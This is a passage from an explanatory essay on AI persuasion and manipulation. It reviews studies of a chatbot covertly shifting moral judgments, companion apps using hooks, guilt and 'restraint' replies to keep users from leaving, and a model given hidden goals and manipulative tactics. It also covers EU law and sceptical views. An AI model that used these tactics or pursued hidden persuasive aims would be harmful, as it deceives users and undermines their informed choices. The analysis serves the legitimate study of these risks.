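The message about Sunday appeals to fear, and the fear is appropriate because the danger is real. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* makes the same point with the example of someone who is afraid because the house is burning. Leaving out the granddaughter would make the message less emotional, but it would also remove one of his best reasons to get vaccinated.

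The last message gives him no decent way to say no, and it invites guilt far out of proportion to the chance that he will infect her. It is manipulative on both the trickery and the pressure accounts, even though flu could kill her. The chatbot's claim to lie awake is also false. El-Sayed and colleagues think that building rapport always carries some risk of deception because, in their view, AI systems have no feelings or bonds to express.

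So both logical and emotional messages can be fair or manipulative. Which they are also depends on context. Giving the man the true figures would be less fair if the chatbot buried them among 25 other claims that he had no time to check. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". The message about Sunday would be harder to defend if the chatbot knew that he had an anxiety disorder and repeated the message every morning.

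El-Sayed and colleagues are somewhat more lenient toward logical appeals when they rank risks. They put deception and stirring up negative emotions in the highest group, but cherry-picking facts in the middle. One argument for this is that a listener can ask for the missing facts, though the man in the example may not know that any are missing. The researchers describe the ranking as inexact and meant only for deciding which problems to work on first.

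### Do feelings hide bad reasoning?

The best reason to be more suspicious of emotion is that it might stop people from noticing a bad argument. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* tested this with 200 fallacious arguments and 800 versions that language models had rewritten to be more emotional. Three people read each argument and chose one of five types of fallacy, or "none".

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the arguments labelled as a given fallacy that really are that fallacy. Recall (R) is the share of the real cases that people found. Then

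F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose 40 arguments are personal attacks, and people label 50 arguments as such, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 30/50 (0.60), recall is 30/40 (0.75), and F1 is 0.67. The study averaged F1 across the types of fallacy.

This average was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. People still judged about 86% of the emotional versions to be fallacious, compared with about 91% of the originals, but they had more trouble saying what the flaw was.

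The readers also named the emotion they felt most strongly. F1 was 0.28 when they felt fear, 0.34 when they felt sadness, 0.44 when they felt nothing in particular and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. Only fear differed significantly from feeling nothing (p = .023), though sadness was borderline (p = .054). Enjoyment didn't, so these results don't show that emotion in general worsens judgment. The comparisons are also correlational, and missing the flaw in a frightening argument could itself make a reader more afraid.

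The overall drop comes from a controlled comparison, but that comparison also has weaknesses. The set contained no sound arguments, so the study can't show whether emotion makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just more reluctant to call anything a fallacy. In an earlier check, the models' rewriting had also changed the original reasoning in 11% of cases. The researchers then dropped the strategy that often disrupted the reasoning, but some of people's apparent mistakes may still have been correct readings of an altered argument.

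The emotional versions were hardly more convincing than the originals (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations). If emotion did interfere with people's reasoning, it would have harmed how they reasoned but had little effect on what they concluded.

### Influence that people may not notice

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested for covert influence on a more subjective matter, moral judgment. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a control chatbot that avoided moral questions.

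The first chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Low ratings, which 26 of them had also given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the control condition barely changed. Views about how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently.

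The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone whose settled view is 5 might answer 6 one day and 4 the next. If they answer 6 first, their next rating will probably be lower whatever the chatbot argues. The steady control average doesn't rule out this drift towards the middle, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose.

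Two results fit this explanation. The low ratings started about twice as far from the overall average of 6.1 as the high ones did, and they moved slightly more than twice as far. The shifts were also slightly larger after two weeks, when people would have forgotten their first answers, whereas persuasion fades in most other experiments. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this kind of drift, but having the chatbot argue in a random direction would have been a more convincing test.

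Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. These ratings aren't enough to support the researchers' conclusion that people were unaware of the influence, because a person can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still find it no more convincing than a neutral one. Asking participants what they thought each chatbot was trying to do would have been a more direct test of awareness.

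Even if the whole effect is real, the study shows manipulation only under some definitions. The chatbot's aim was hidden, which some accounts consider enough to make its influence manipulative. But the experiment didn't vary the kind of appeal, and the chatbot may have given people good reasons to reconsider.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and their makers earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, had none.

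GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit is therefore good evidence of how the apps reply to a goodbye after four exchanges, but not of how often real users get such replies. The researchers also sampled real conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish, and found that 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye, depending on the chatbot.

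The researchers then ran experiments with five of the tactics. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly chosen reply. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
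|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |

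The hook kept people talking the longest and didn't significantly increase their desire to quit. It worked by making them curious. Guilt didn't explain the effect of any of the tactics, though De Freitas and colleagues point out that 15 minutes with a chatbot may be too short for guilt to matter. The most emotional replies put people off. The hook offered information, so a regulator who looked only for guilt trips would miss the most effective tactic.

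The effects are less alarming than they look. The experimental software determined when participants said goodbye, so many of them may not have wanted to leave. Of those who sent further messages, 75% repeated that they were going. The neutral farewell also didn't invite an answer, while most of the other replies did, so a harmless question such as "Will you be back tomorrow?" might have kept people typing too.

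### Testing for manipulation in several domains

The largest laboratory test of harmful manipulation so far is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side.

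Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal. Only one was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was told not to invent information or deceive people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's.

Surprisingly, the two versions were about equally persuasive on most measures, but the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views about the investments and reversed more people's preferences between supplements. Similarly, in the shopping and coping experiment, giving agents with hidden aims a list of tactics added little to the effect of the aim itself.

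Compared with the cards, the model had its largest effects on financial choices and its smallest on health. That doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as focus group reviews, and participants found the model duller and more repetitive on health. The domains also differ in many ways besides objectivity. Even the financial task had no checkable answer, because the funds were fictional.

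People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade, as with guilt in the donation dialogues.

A more basic problem is that the test didn't count cherry-picked statistics as manipulation, although Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include misrepresenting information. The researchers looked for eight tactics: guilt, fear, disparaging others, two kinds of induced doubt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. A reply like the clinic's selective message would not be flagged, so the results can't be used to measure how much of the persuasion in either version came from misleading facts. This matters because, in the British political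 experiments, pushing models to supply more facts also lowered their accuracy.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm.

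The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it but don't bind courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims and gives accurate information.

The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments delayed some other duties but left the ban on manipulation in force and added new bans to Article 5. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, became illegal on 2 December. A company that breaks any Article 5 ban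 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can cover deception that relies on factual claims, because it applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones and doesn't mention emotion. False statistics are the clearest case. Selective but true statistics are harder to classify, though a court could find them deceptive if they predictably mislead people.

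It can also be unclear whether manipulation has to be intended. A company might tell a model to be as persuasive as possible, and the model might make false claims as a by-product. The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban suggests that someone has to intend the manipulation, but the ban also covers systems that only have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate.

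The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases than either of these. The clinic's chatbot would be legal under this article even if it used all four messages, because the man would end up with a useful vaccine. Using either the selective message or the emotional pressure to make him replace his heart medicine with a herbal supplement could be illegal. A companion app is unlikely to cause significant harm each time it delays someone's goodbye by a minute, although the minutes may add up. It's also hard to say what harm a voter suffers by choosing a different candidate because of a false claim.

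This requirement makes compliance with the ban hard to test in advance. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour instead. They argue that developers should also look for manipulative tactics directly, because a model's behaviour is easier to observe before release than the harm it causes.

### Is the danger overstated?

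Sceptics argue that experiments exaggerate what chatbots can do outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the persuasion in these studies is real, but thinks that getting someone's attention is the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaigning. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

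In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the American midterm elections that November and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience. Tadepalli thinks experiments show "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to listen.

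The reply rate is the most informative of these figures. Of 10,000 voters, 170 would answer the chatbot and 17 to 34 would stay for an hour. If the chatbot changed the votes of a hypothetical 5% of those who answered, the campaign would gain eight or nine votes.

But an effect of that size wouldn't be visible in the results even if it existed, so not seeing it is weak evidence against it. The election result is also weak evidence, because many things decide an election and an AI-generated ad lacks the back-and-forth of conversation, where language models have done best. Successful covert operations are also less likely to be discovered than clumsy ones.

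The argument about attention is strongest for strangers who send unwanted messages. Tadepalli's essay is explicitly about political and social media persuasion. The argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that someone already consults every day, or to a companion app whose user has come to talk. But the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant changed opinions very little, which suggests that having people's attention isn't enough to persuade them if the subject rarely comes up.

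Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, agrees with much of the sceptical case about the present but disagrees about what comes next. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) concludes that AI probably doesn't yet outdo professionals outside the lab, and adds that researchers measure persuasion much less well than they measure skill in mathematics or hacking. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and might then spread false beliefs when good judgment matters most or fix in place preferences that people would have abandoned after reflection. This claim is about more capable systems, so neither evidence from the 2026 elections nor a laboratory result from 2026 settles it.

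*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests that such systems might not need to manipulate anyone. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could find many actions that benefit both its owner and the listener, so honest argument alone could make it extremely persuasive. But a listener can gain from a proposal and still lose out because the AI didn't mention a better one. An AI that recommended a good pension to a customer without mentioning a cheaper one would be telling the truth selectively, like the clinic's chatbot.
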